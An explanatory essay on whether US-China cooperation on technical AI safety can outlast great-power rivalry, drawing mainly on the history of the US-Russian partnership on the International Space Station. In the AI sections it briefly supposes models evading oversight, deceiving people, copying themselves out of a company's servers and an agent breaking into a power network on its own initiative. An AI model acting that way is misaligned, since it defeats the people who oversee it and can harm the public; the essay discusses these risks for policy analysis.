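# Can technical cooperation on AI safety survive great-power rivalry?

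## What would rivals be cooperating on, and why would they want to?

The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada jointly run the International Space Station, which has had people aboard since 2000. On July 14, 2026, a Russian Soyuz spacecraft brought the American Anil Menon and the Russians Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina there for an eight-month stay. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, watched the launch in Kazakhstan, the first NASA chief to visit the site in eight years. By then Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for more than four years and was under Western sanctions. Other plans for joint work in space fell apart during the war, including a possible Russian part in Artemis, NASA's lunar research programme. ABC News' *US-Russian crew arrives at the International Space Station for 8-month mission* (2026) reports that the Russian space corporation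 Roscosmos turned to China's lunar mission instead.

The United States and Russia are still extending their cooperation on the space station. In October 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, announced an extension to 2030 of the exchange under which Russians fly on American Crew Dragon capsules and Americans on Soyuz. He said the Americans had asked for it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*. A NASA spokesman, Joshua Finch, confirmed in November that the exchange would continue. He said it keeps people on board who are trained for critical maintenance and spacewalks, according to Говорит Москва's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*.

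*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the station among the cases in which rival powers pooled their resources on a strategic technology. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. (The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed "Super Intelligence" instead, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains.) Whether such arrangements could outlast a bad year between the two countries depends a good deal on what they would be doing together.

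### The work itself

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including ways to test and monitor them. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union named two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The statement also covers copyright, energy use, education and access for small companies. Much of what diplomats call AI cooperation concerns issues like these, and countries can do a lot of it without doing any technical safety work.

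Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or pursue an agreed goal separately, and collaboration, in which they pursue the goal jointly. They note that scholars use these terms inconsistently. Their example of coordination is the Seoul statement, in which ministers affirmed a shared intent but left each country to decide how, or whether, to act on it. The ministers also wrote that their countries planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines, so a coordinating text can include plans for later collaboration.

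Bucknall and colleagues cite the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies set up to study and test advanced models, as an example of collaboration. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, before its release. The joint test required both institutes to take part, whereas a minister who repudiates a statement of intent leaves the other signatories in about the same position as before.

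Neither example involves both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. China did not sign the Seoul statement, and Britain is one of America's closest allies. The United States and China were both among the 86 countries that endorsed a declaration on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" after a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). To find rivals actually collaborating on a safety problem, one has to go back to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification in projects such as the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping to advance arms control agreements.

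Most proposals for AI concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier when negotiations start may be well behind it when they finish, so an agreement that refers to particular models or to a fixed level of ability will become outdated.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It can be as simple as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored problems. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, which is one way to find out whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon. In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools and a long task to work on by itself. The difference between "can" and "tends to" matters in practice because a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, or may do so often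 but badly.

Verification means checking that a claim about an AI system or its hardware is true, especially a claim that a rival makes. Bucknall and colleagues borrow an example to show how it differs from evaluation. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model was trained on, while a verifier starts with a model, a dataset and a claim that the model was trained on that dataset, and has to confirm or refute the claim. Verifiers might also check claims about how much computing power a company used in a training run, or where a country's data centres are and what they contain. (Computer scientists often use "verification" more narrowly, for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.) Friends could do without much of this checking, but rivals who agree on a limit need some way of knowing that the other side is keeping to it.

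"Incident" is the least settled of these terms. Roughly, it means an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. But it is unclear whether a government should notify a rival if a model copies itself out of a domestic company's servers and engineers delete the copy within the hour, or if an internal test produces an alarming result. The sentences in which Washington and Beijing announced their channel don't define the term. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on a common definition, and on rules for how serious an event must be before anyone reports it, what the report should contain and who should get it. They also observe that the existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss events that nobody publicised.

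### Why rivals cooperate at all

The most obvious reason for rivals to cooperate is that they face dangers neither can manage alone. Some dangers cross borders whatever governments do, which is why the United States and China have agreed to work jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Others require restraint on both sides, since a country that holds back alone may fall behind. In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons would stay under human control, an agreement that Bucknall and colleagues place in this second category.

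This motive applies readily to AI. A dangerous model trained in one country can do damage in another, and a developer who fears losing a race has a reason to skimp on precautions. But governments act on a shared danger when they both believe it is real and roughly agree on how bad it is. A government that suspects its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down will be reluctant to help.

The country in the lead can sometimes gain by sharing safety technology without getting anything in return. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think a country could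 likewise share an AI safety technique, such as one that reliably lowers the risk of a system copying or improving itself without human approval. This approach would not suit the quite a few safety techniques that also make a rival's models stronger.

Rivals also cooperate because they fear a war starting by mistake. Under the Open Skies Treaty, member countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, with sensors of an agreed type and resolution. Regular observation gave each military less reason to assume the worst about the others. With AI, the corresponding fear is that a government will mistake something no one ordered for an attack. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network on its own initiative, it might look exactly like a state operation to the country that was hit.

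Washington and Beijing seem to see the connection. When they agreed on the incident channel, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). It is harder to judge how firm the commitment is. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement, and the channel appears to rest on matching announcements from the two capitals.

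Rivals may also cooperate to save money. The station let each country draw on the other's abilities in space, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, spreads a very large cost over several powers that otherwise compete, though it is nine years behind schedule. This motive is much weaker for AI. American and Chinese developers already train frontier models without each other's money, and most safety research costs very little compared with a space station. Some of it does need a great deal of computing power, and Bucknall and colleagues raise the possibility of a shared international computing cluster for safety research, based partly on the example of the station, but this is only a proposal so far.

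The lack of a shared expense in AI safety cooperation may matter more than it first appears to. Partners who split the cost of a large machine end up with something that is hard to divide, and the United States and Russia built the International Space Station so that each half relies on the other. Partners who share only a fear of catastrophe have no such dependence to hold them together when relations worsen.

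These are governments' motives, but scientists and companies have their own. A researcher may want to work with the best person on a problem, even if that person lives in the rival country, and a company may want its products to work with those sold in a market it depends on. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, while their governments have done far less together on AI.

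### Starting, lasting and helping

Insulation is the degree to which a joint activity continues when the wider relationship between its partners worsens. The space station has had a great deal of it, while the plans for Russia to join Artemis had very little. Both projects involved the United States and Russia, the same war strained relations between them, and a partner would have been useful in each. So a good motive for cooperating cannot fully explain why the station partnership continued and the Artemis plans did not.

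People who argue about cooperation between rivals often conflate three separate questions: whether it will start, whether it will last, and whether it will make anyone safer. The New Delhi declaration started without trouble and will probably survive any quarrel between its signatories, since it obliges them to do nothing, but it is hard to see whom it protects. The gift of the permissive action link designs to the Soviet Union is close to the opposite case. Its benefit did not depend on a continuing joint project or good relations, because the Soviet Union could not unlearn what it had been told.

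Durability therefore matters more for some kinds of cooperation than for others. If two institutes study verification methods for three years and then fall out, anyone can still use the papers they published, so such research can be worth doing even if it is poorly insulated from the rivalry. An incident channel has hardly any value in calm times beyond practice. It is most needed in a crisis, when relations are likely to be at their worst and a government may be most tempted to stop answering, so a poorly insulated channel is close to worthless.

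Evidence on the benefits of cooperation is limited. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperating in four areas of technical work, and judged verification research and writing shared protocols to be less risky for rivals than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. They left the benefits of each area to later research. Ranking the areas by risk doesn't show whether an area is low-risk because the work is well chosen or because little of importance happens in it.

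The rivals also differ between the two cases. The space station's main partners are the United States and Russia, which fell out over Ukraine. That dispute had nothing to do with keeping a laboratory in orbit, so each could punish the other elsewhere and leave the station alone. The two leading powers in AI, the United States and China, are competing over AI itself. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China with the declared aim of protecting its lead in AI, and a joint safety project would have to operate inside the field where each country is trying to beat the other. Government agencies run the space station, but companies build most frontier models, so a promise from Washington or Beijing to open a model to joint testing is only as reliable as that government's control over the company that owns it.

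## How did the space station partners come to depend on each other?

At the start of 1993 the United States and Russia were each planning a space station, and both were short of money for it. NASA had been working since 1984 on a station called Freedom, with Europe, Japan and Canada as partners. It had spent $9 billion on designs and launched nothing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped the International Space Station*. Russia wanted a successor to its ageing station Mir. In March the heads of the Russian Space Agency (the forerunner of Roscosmos) and of Energia, the company that builds Soyuz, wrote to NASA and proposed merging the two projects, which they thought could save billions of dollars.

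*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes how the Americans slowly came to accept a larger Russian role. In June NASA gave President Clinton three cheaper designs for the space station Freedom, none of which used much Russian hardware beyond Soyuz capsules as lifeboats. That month the House of Representatives approved the station's budget by one vote, 216 to 215.

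Another obstacle was a Russian company's contract to sell India two rocket engines and the technology for making more. The United States considered this a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which countries limit their exports of missile technology, and refused to go further on joint space work until Russia gave way. On July 15 Russia agreed to deliver the engines but keep the technology. The next day NASA and the Russian space agency signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station. Diplomats use the term "issue linkage" for making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another. Russia joined the station partly by making a concession on missile technology, although people now cite the station as an example of cooperation that rivals keep separate from their disputes.

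The two governments settled the outline on September 2. American shuttles would first fly to Mir, then the two countries would assemble a small joint station, and finally the other partners would add to it. The United States agreed to pay $400 million for Russian services in the first two stages. The existing partners invited Russia to join on December 6, and it accepted within two weeks.

### What the Americans hoped to gain

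NASA estimated that Russian help would cut the cost of completing the station from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion, mainly because assembly would finish 15 months sooner. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found no net saving. GAO's *Space Station* (1994) calculated that Russian participation would add $0.4 billion to the station's own budget, because Russia would contribute less hardware than NASA had assumed, and at least another $1.4 billion to other NASA programmes. NASA officials objected to counting the $1.4 billion.

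Some of the extra cost came from changing the station's planned orbit. NASA had intended to fly the station at an angle of 28.8 degrees to the equator, which suits launches from Florida. Russian rockets cannot easily reach that orbit because they launch from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, much further north. NASA therefore changed the angle to 51.6 degrees, which reduced the load a shuttle could carry to the station by about 13,000 pounds, and the agency had to pay for improvements to the shuttle. The new orbit committed the partners in a way a contract could not, because nobody would move the station back once it was finished.

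The United States also wanted to learn from Russia's experience of keeping crews on Mir for long periods. Shuttle flights to Mir were meant to give American astronauts a combined total of up to two years of practice.

American officials also feared that Russian rocket specialists whose employers could no longer pay them would sell their skills to governments that were building missiles. NASA's purchases from Russia, nearly $650 million over fiscal years 1994 to 1997, were partly meant to keep those specialists employed in Russia, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

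It is hard to tell how well this worked. In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar brought together specialists on Russia and security. NASA funded the meeting but left them free to run it as they chose. Nearly all the specialists thought the Russian space industry had changed a great deal, moving from military to civilian control and following export rules. They saw much less effect on Russian policy as a whole, and nobody had seriously tried to measure either effect.

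### Russia on the critical path

NASA could have pursued most of these aims without making the station depend on Russia. In its other joint projects, it kept Russian parts off the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. The Office of Technology Assessment called the station the exception and the risk unprecedented. It also warned that a political or military crisis might lead either country to pull out, and that the United States had little money to make up for a missing Russian part.

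Under the plan of November 1993, the station would begin with two Russian-built modules and an American laboratory. The United States paid for the first module, a cargo and power block called Zarya, which reached orbit in late 1998. Russia was to pay for the second, the service module Zvezda, which would hold the living quarters and life support for the early crews. Zvezda ran late because the Russian government was short of money. In April 1999, GAO officials told Congress that NASA was preparing for a further delay and for the possibility that Russia would not provide the Progress cargo ships needed to keep the station at its proper height (*Space Station*, 1999). NASA put the cost of protecting itself against Russian failure to deliver at $1.2 billion, according to GAO's *Space Station* report later that year. That was more than half of what Russian participation was originally expected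 to save.

Zvezda was launched in July 2000, and the first crew moved in that November. The political break that had worried the analysts had not happened by then, but Russia's lack of money had delayed the station.

### The 1998 agreement

On January 29, 1998, in Washington, fifteen governments signed the agreement that still governs the station. The Dutch government printed the full English text in its treaty series as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). Each partner owns the modules it provides, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens on board. For patent purposes, an invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered the module. If an astronaut harms someone from another country, the victim's country can prosecute only if the astronaut's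 government agrees or does not promise within 90 days that it will submit the case to its own prosecutors.

The United States leads the overall management, and the partners aim for consensus. Each pays for its own modules and a share of the common running costs. The partners try to avoid paying one another in cash. A partner that provides infrastructure, such as power, receives a fixed share of the time in other partners' laboratories, and any partner may barter or sell what it doesn't use. A partner can also cover its share of the running costs by doing work for the others. No government has to spend money that its legislature has not approved, and a funding shortfall of roughly this kind caused the problems with Zvezda.

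Under the station's rules on technical data, partners normally share without restriction the data needed to connect the modules and keep them safe. They can limit how others use any detailed design or manufacturing data they hand over, and no country has to transfer anything if that would break its own laws. The engineering also helped rivals protect sensitive technology. According to Smithsonian magazine, NASA had already planned "clean" connections for Freedom, with no sensitive components where one country's module met another's. NASA can therefore rely on Russian engines without learning how to build them. The same secrecy probably makes each side slower to replace the other's parts.

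The 1998 space station agreement lets any country withdraw by giving one year's written notice. If Canada leaves, it must make sure the United States can keep using the robotic arm it supplied, and must hand over drawings, software and spare parts in return for compensation. The agreement places no such duty on Russia. If Russia left, the partners would only have to "endeavour to reach agreement" on the terms, and Russia would still own its modules. So what a partner loses by leaving has to result from something other than the treaty.

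### Who does what

The station flies about 250 miles up, where air drag lowers it by roughly two kilometres a month. Engines must periodically push it back up, which is called a reboost, and move it out of the way of debris. In its public account of the station, NASA says Russia does all of this work. The engines are on the Russian modules and on visiting Progress ships, which also bring the propellant, according to an earlier version of the account that SciTechDaily reprinted. In 1998 only Russia and Europe had committed to provide craft for reboosting, and Europe's last supply ship left in 2015.

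The United States and Russia share the work of keeping the station pointed the right way, known as attitude control. American gyroscopes do it from day to day. These heavy spinning wheels turn the station when they are tilted, without using any propellant. They can absorb only so much momentum before Russian thrusters have to fire to reset them. The thrusters also take over when a spacecraft docks.

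In turn, the large American solar arrays send electricity to the Russian modules to supplement what those modules generate. American relay satellites carry voice and data between the station and the ground. Under the 1998 agreement, the United States and Russia were each to provide a main communications network, so Russia has some capacity of its own.

Russia and the United States both deliver cargo to the station. Russia's Progress carries supplies and propellant. Of the two American cargo ships, SpaceX's Cargo Dragon can also bring experiments back to Earth, while Northrop Grumman's Cygnus burns up on reentry.

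Crews travel on Russia's Soyuz or SpaceX's Crew Dragon, and the spacecraft usually stays attached so that they can escape in it. In 1994 Russia agreed to provide Soyuz lifeboats only until assembly was complete, after which NASA was to supply its own. Assembly ended in 2011, but NASA had no such craft until 2020, so crews kept relying on Soyuz.

### What each side would lose

Partners are interdependent when each needs something from the other that it cannot soon replace. NASA has said that neither side of the station can currently function without the other. NASA has an interest in keeping the partnership together, so this strong claim is worth checking against how the station's equipment works.

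If Russia withdrew its thrusters and cargo ships, the first problem would probably be controlling the station's orientation. The gyroscopes would keep working until they reached their limits, and the station would then need thrusters from somewhere else. Dodging debris and receiving docking ships safely would also be harder. Loss of height would take much longer to become dangerous. In the planned disposal of the station, natural drag lowers it much of the way over nearly three years, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). But if the station were abandoned, all 925,000-plus pounds of it would eventually fall with no control over where it landed.

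If the Americans left, the Russian modules would immediately lose the extra electricity and the relay satellites. Without the American gyroscopes, Russian thrusters would have to control the station's attitude all the time, using propellant faster. Russian crews could still travel to and from the station, and they might be able to keep a reduced outpost going for a while on their own power, but it would be a poor substitute for what they have. RussianSpaceWeb's *The Russian Segment* reports a 2015 estimate that Russia had paid about 10 percent of the programme's cost and had access to about 30 percent of its resources.

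One year's notice is too short to replace any of this. Roscosmos needs about three years to build a Soyuz. In June 2024 NASA hired SpaceX, for $843 million, to build a craft that will steer the station into the Pacific at the end of its life. The craft is due to launch in 2029, which NASA counts as five and a half years after the contract. The NASA Office of Inspector General called that schedule unrealistic because comparable NASA programmes have taken about eight and a half years. The plan still calls for two Russian Progress ships to help with the descent.

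Because the partners depend on each other, each also has to live with faults in the other's equipment. A tunnel attached to Russia's Zvezda module has been leaking air for years, and in 2024 NASA gave the leak its highest risk rating. Roscosmos has shared metal samples and investigation reports, but it is responsible for certifying that its own modules are safe, so NASA has to rely on its judgement. As of September 2024, the two agencies had not agreed on the point at which the leak would become intolerable.

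### Nine years of Soyuz

The United States depended on Russia most heavily for carrying astronauts to the station, which nobody had planned. NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011 and expected private American spacecraft to take over by 2015. Congress gave the programme less money than NASA had asked for, which pushed the date to 2017, and then Boeing and SpaceX had problems with parachutes, engines and escape systems. From the shuttle's retirement until 2020, every astronaut who went to the station travelled on a Russian Soyuz.

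Roscosmos charged NASA more and more to fly astronauts to the station. From 2006 to 2020, NASA bought 70 seats for itself and its partners for about $3.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). The price per seat averaged $55.4 million, rising from $21.3 million at the start to $86 million at the end. NASA bought five of the seats from Boeing, which had obtained them from Energia to settle a dispute over a failed rocket venture.

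Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion* blamed the increase on Russia's temporary monopoly, which was surely part of the reason, since NASA had no other seller. GeekWire reported that the inspector general estimated a seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon at $55 million and one on Boeing's Starliner at $90 million, so the last Soyuz seats cost far more than SpaceX's but slightly less than Boeing's. Whether or not the price was fair, Roscosmos used its position to raise money, but it kept selling seats.

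NASA also needed an exemption to buy Soyuz seats, because an American law against the spread of weapons to Iran, North Korea and Syria restricted payments to the Russian government. In 2019 the exemption was about to run out, and it was doubtful that NASA could get more seats in time, because the wait for a new Soyuz was three years. The NASA Office of Inspector General expected the crew on the American side to fall from three to one in the spring of 2020, which would have left little time for anything but maintenance.

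Crew Dragon ended the monopoly later that year. It had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Starliner is unlikely to be certified before 2027. American cargo ships have also begun to do some of the reboosting. A Cygnus raised the station's orbit in June 2022, and a Cargo Dragon did so in November 2024. This gives NASA some protection if Progress ships stop coming, but occasional reboosts fall far short of fully replacing Russian thrusters. In September 2024 the inspector general still described the station's propulsion as reliant on Russia.

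The partners also depend on each other to some extent for crew transport. In December 2022 something, probably a tiny meteoroid or a piece of debris, punctured the cooling system of a docked Soyuz that had brought up two Russians and the American Frank Rubio. NASA had no spare vehicle to send. Engineers found that a Crew Dragon could carry one of the three in an emergency, without a proper seat or life support, but the other two would have had no way home. Roscosmos sent up an empty Soyuz, and Rubio returned in it after 371 days in space.

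NASA now also depends on a single American rocket. Crew Dragon and both American cargo ships fly on SpaceX's Falcon 9, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation* (2026). If a fault grounded the Falcon 9, Soyuz would again be the only way to send up a crew, which is a large part of why NASA and Roscosmos still give each other seats.

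## How did the station keep operating through sanctions and war?

Since 2000 the United States has adopted three measures against Russia that could have stopped NASA from running the station with Roscosmos: a ban on payments, an order cutting off contact, and export controls. Each time, Congress or the officials in charge allowed work on the station to continue. Russian leaders have also threatened several times to leave, but Russia has stayed so far.

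### The ban on payments

On March 14, 2000, President Clinton signed the *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000*, which Congress hoped would stop Russian organisations and others from helping Iran build missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Section 6 used the station as leverage by barring the American government from making "extraordinary payments in connection with the International Space Station" to the Russian space agency, roughly those that existing contracts did not already require. The ban would lift only if the president determined that Russia was taking steps to prevent proliferation, according to Squassoni and Smith's *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (2005). He also had to determine that neither the agency nor any organisation under its control had made certain transfers to Iran in the previous year, and to notify four congressional committees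 at least five days ahead.

Clinton wrote in his signing statement (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2000) that the law "does not affect Russia's important role as an ISS partner". This was true in that Russia kept its modules and rights, but Russia was short of money, and the law restricted what NASA could do about it.

The law did allow a few purchases. In June 2000, Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on a Payment* said that NASA would pay the Russian agency $14 million under one of the exceptions. The money bought Russian parts for two modules meant to make NASA less dependent on Russia: a pressure dome for the Interim Control Module, which NASA was preparing in case the Russian module Zvezda never arrived, and docking hardware for a planned American propulsion module.

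Benjamin Gilman, the congressman who had introduced the bill, complained in October 2000 that nobody was working on the law full time and that officials had waited two months before asking the CIA for the information they needed for their first report to Congress. In a statement that SpaceNews published, he also accused NASA of planning to treat the payments ban even more loosely.

NASA needed a much larger exemption after 2004, when President George W. Bush announced that the space shuttle would retire in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* explains that this would leave NASA dependent on Soyuz, but the law restricted payments for it. In 2005 Congress narrowed the definition of an extraordinary payment. The amendment, reprinted by SpaceRef, excluded payments before January 1, 2012, for work "necessary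 to meet United States obligations under the Agreement" of 1998 or related contracts.

The 1998 agreement was a treaty with a list of obligations, which made it easier for Congress to define an exemption in a statute than a looser arrangement would have. The exemption had an expiry date, so NASA had to keep returning to Congress, which extended it in 2008 and 2013. The 2013 extension ran to the end of 2020, the deadline that worried NASA's inspector general in 2019.

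Section 6 was an attempt at issue linkage, and Washington gave way first by amending the law. If Russia had met the law's conditions, the president could have lifted the ban without an amendment.

### Crimea and the contact ban

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. On April 2, Michael O'Brien, the NASA official responsible for international relations, told colleagues that the government had suspended NASA's contacts with Russian officials "unless the activity has been specifically excepted", according to SpaceRef's *NASA Internal Memo* (2014). The order covered travel, visits, two-way meetings, email and video calls. The Moscow Times' *NASA Suspends Cooperation With Russia Over Crimea* (2014) quotes the station's exemption: "At the present time, only operational International Space Station activities have been excepted."

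"At the present time" is a weak guarantee, since another email could have ended the exception. But the exception covered most of NASA's dealings with Russia, according to CBS News' *Space station exempt from ban on NASA-Russia contact* (2014), which describes the memo as apparently part of a wider State Department directive to several agencies. NASA staff could also attend meetings with Russians if other countries were there, according to the Associated Press' *NASA cuts ties with Russia except on space station* (2014). John Logsdon, a space historian who had studied the partnership's origins, told the AP that cutting off access to the station would have meant the end of it.

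The memo left projects outside the exception in doubt. NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars carries a neutron detector that Roscosmos provided, and Russian scientists lead the work on it. In *How Does NASA's Ban on Russian Contact Affect Curiosity?* (2014), Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group, pointed out that the memo raised questions about this work.

At the end of April Washington tightened its sanctions. The United States was then relying on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft to get its astronauts to the station, and Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of space, suggested it use a trampoline instead. Two weeks later he said Russia would not agree to keep the station going past 2020 and called the United States an "unreliable partner" that "politicizes everything". NASA replied that it had received no official notice of any change, according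 to the World Science Festival.

Roscosmos kept selling NASA seats. In February 2015 it decided to stay until about 2024.

### The invasion and the export controls

On February 24, 2022, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States imposed export controls the same day. Exporters now needed a licence to send Russia a wide range of electronics, computers, sensors and aerospace equipment, and the Commerce Department would review applications under a "policy of denial". The Federal Register rule, *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022), made some exceptions "to minimize unintended consequences". Officials would consider applications case by case if the goods were needed for flight safety or humanitarian aid, for example, or to "enable government space cooperation".

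This gave the station less protection than the 2014 memo had. A company that wanted to send Russia a controlled part for joint work in orbit still had to apply to the U.S. Department of Commerce, which could refuse. But the exception lasted, and when the government placed similar controls on Belarus, the department again listed government space cooperation among the cases it would consider individually.

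Rogozin was running Roscosmos by then. On the day of the invasion, President Biden said the sanctions would damage Russia's space programme, and Rogozin asked on Twitter who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. In early March, a Russian state news agency posted a video in which the Russian modules detached and flew off, leaving the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind. Vande Hei came home on schedule on March 30, on a Soyuz with two Russian crewmates.

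In July 2022, Roscosmos published photographs of three cosmonauts on the station with the flags of the Russian-backed separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. NASA publicly rebuked Russia for using the station to support the war. The following week, the two agencies announced an agreement to fly each other's crews, and President Putin replaced Dmitry Rogozin as head of Roscosmos the same day.

His successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin within two weeks that Russia had decided to leave the station after 2024. Nine months later Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

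The Russian officials who announced withdrawals in 2014 and 2022 each named the date on which Russia's existing commitment ran out, so they were threatening only to let it lapse. Russia has never given the year's notice that leaving earlier would have required. By contrast, the threats about a falling station implied that Russia might stop its present work, but its ships continued to raise the station's orbit throughout.

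### How the seat swap works

A Soyuz brings three people to the station and a Crew Dragon normally brings four. If every Russian travelled on Soyuz and everyone else on Crew Dragon, grounding either spacecraft could leave half the station without anyone trained to run it. Because people leave in the spacecraft assigned to them, a sick crew member or a damaged Soyuz might send all three Russians home at once, with the same result.

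Under the swap, each Soyuz carries an American and each Crew Dragon carries a Russian. If either spacecraft has to leave with its crew, there is still a Russian aboard to look after the Russian segment and an American to look after the American one. One person could not do all the usual work, and most of the research would stop, but that person could make repairs and respond to alarms.

The agencies exchange seats without paying each other. In September 2022, Frank Rubio became the first American to fly under the agreement. Two weeks later, Anna Kikina became the first Russian to fly on a Crew Dragon.

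An accident at Baikonur in November 2025 showed why the Americans want the arrangement even though they have their own spacecraft. A service platform collapsed at the launch pad Russia uses for its crews and cargo, and a series of delays followed, according to Anatoly Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*. A longer shutdown would have left Crew Dragon as the only way to bring new cosmonauts to the Russian segment.

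It is a little uncertain how long the swaps are formally agreed to last. In July 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, who now heads Roscosmos, said they would continue until the station retired. NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel, was asked about an extension in August. She said that the agencies usually settle their plans 12 to 18 months ahead and had agreed on swaps for that period, according to Sputnik's *美航空航天局计划将与俄航天集团的交叉飞行协议延长一年至一年半* (2026). The October announcement that swaps would run to 2030 is therefore probably a statement of shared intention, and the agencies will name the crews a year or so at a time.

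### Accidents, debris and a leak

Technical failures, not sanctions, caused some of the partnership's worst moments. On July 29, 2021, a few hours after the new Russian laboratory module Nauka docked, its thrusters began firing without a command. They turned the station about one and a half times before it was back under control. Flight controllers used the engines on Zvezda and a docked Progress to push against Nauka until the firing stopped. Russian engineers blamed a software fault. NASA declared a spacecraft emergency, but nobody was hurt, and the partners kept the module.

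On November 15, 2021, the Russian military deliberately destroyed an old Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1408, in a missile test, breaking it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The seven people on the station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their spacecraft in case debris hit the station. NASA condemned the test. In June 2022, a Russian Progress cargo ship fired its engines to move the station out of the path of a piece of the satellite.

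In 2019, engineers first noticed the leak in the tunnel leading to one of Zvezda's docking ports. In October 2020, cosmonauts found a crack about four centimetres long and covered it, which slowed the leak but did not stop it, according to Kommersant's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026).

By June 5, 2026, NASA and Roscosmos had argued for months about the cause of the leak and how to fix it, Reuters' *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) reports. Roscosmos planned an extensive repair in the tunnel that day, and NASA ordered five people to wait in a Crew Dragon, ready to leave the station. An unnamed NASA official told Reuters that the loss of air had risen that day from about one pound to two pounds. Two cosmonauts stayed outside the capsule to work on the problem. NASA cancelled the order about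 two hours later because the Russians had decided only to take measurements.

Lee Billings suggests in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (2026) that the two control centres may have misunderstood each other. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told him that the crew was probably in no immediate danger, since the station carries enough air to replace what leaks out. McDowell worried that a small crack might suddenly grow, which he considered unlikely but which could destroy the station and kill everyone on it.

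The leak continued after a repair that seemed to have worked. In August, *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that the module had stopped losing air and that NASA had confirmed the repair worked. In October, unnamed NASA officials told the American site Ars Technica that the partners might take the tunnel out of use because it was still leaking.

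Bakanov denied this on October 29, saying that Roscosmos was not mothballing anything. His deputy, Sergei Krikalev, said the tunnel's pressure was being held at 200 to 250 millimetres of mercury, at most about a third of normal air pressure. He added that ships docked at the port could still refuel the station and raise its orbit. Zak reports that the partners have decided to keep the tunnel closed for good.

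The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The port at the end of the tunnel still works, but the crew can no longer unload cargo through it. Progress MS-36, launched on November 24, was therefore due to dock first at another Russian module, Poisk, to be unloaded. It would then move to the back of Zvezda, where its engines line up with the station's main axis and can push most effectively. Mike Wall's *Russia launches Progress cargo ship to the International Space Station* (2026) also mentions the unusual change of ports. Zak expects later cargo missions to do the same until the station's end, so the partners have adapted to the leak without publicly agreeing on what to call it.

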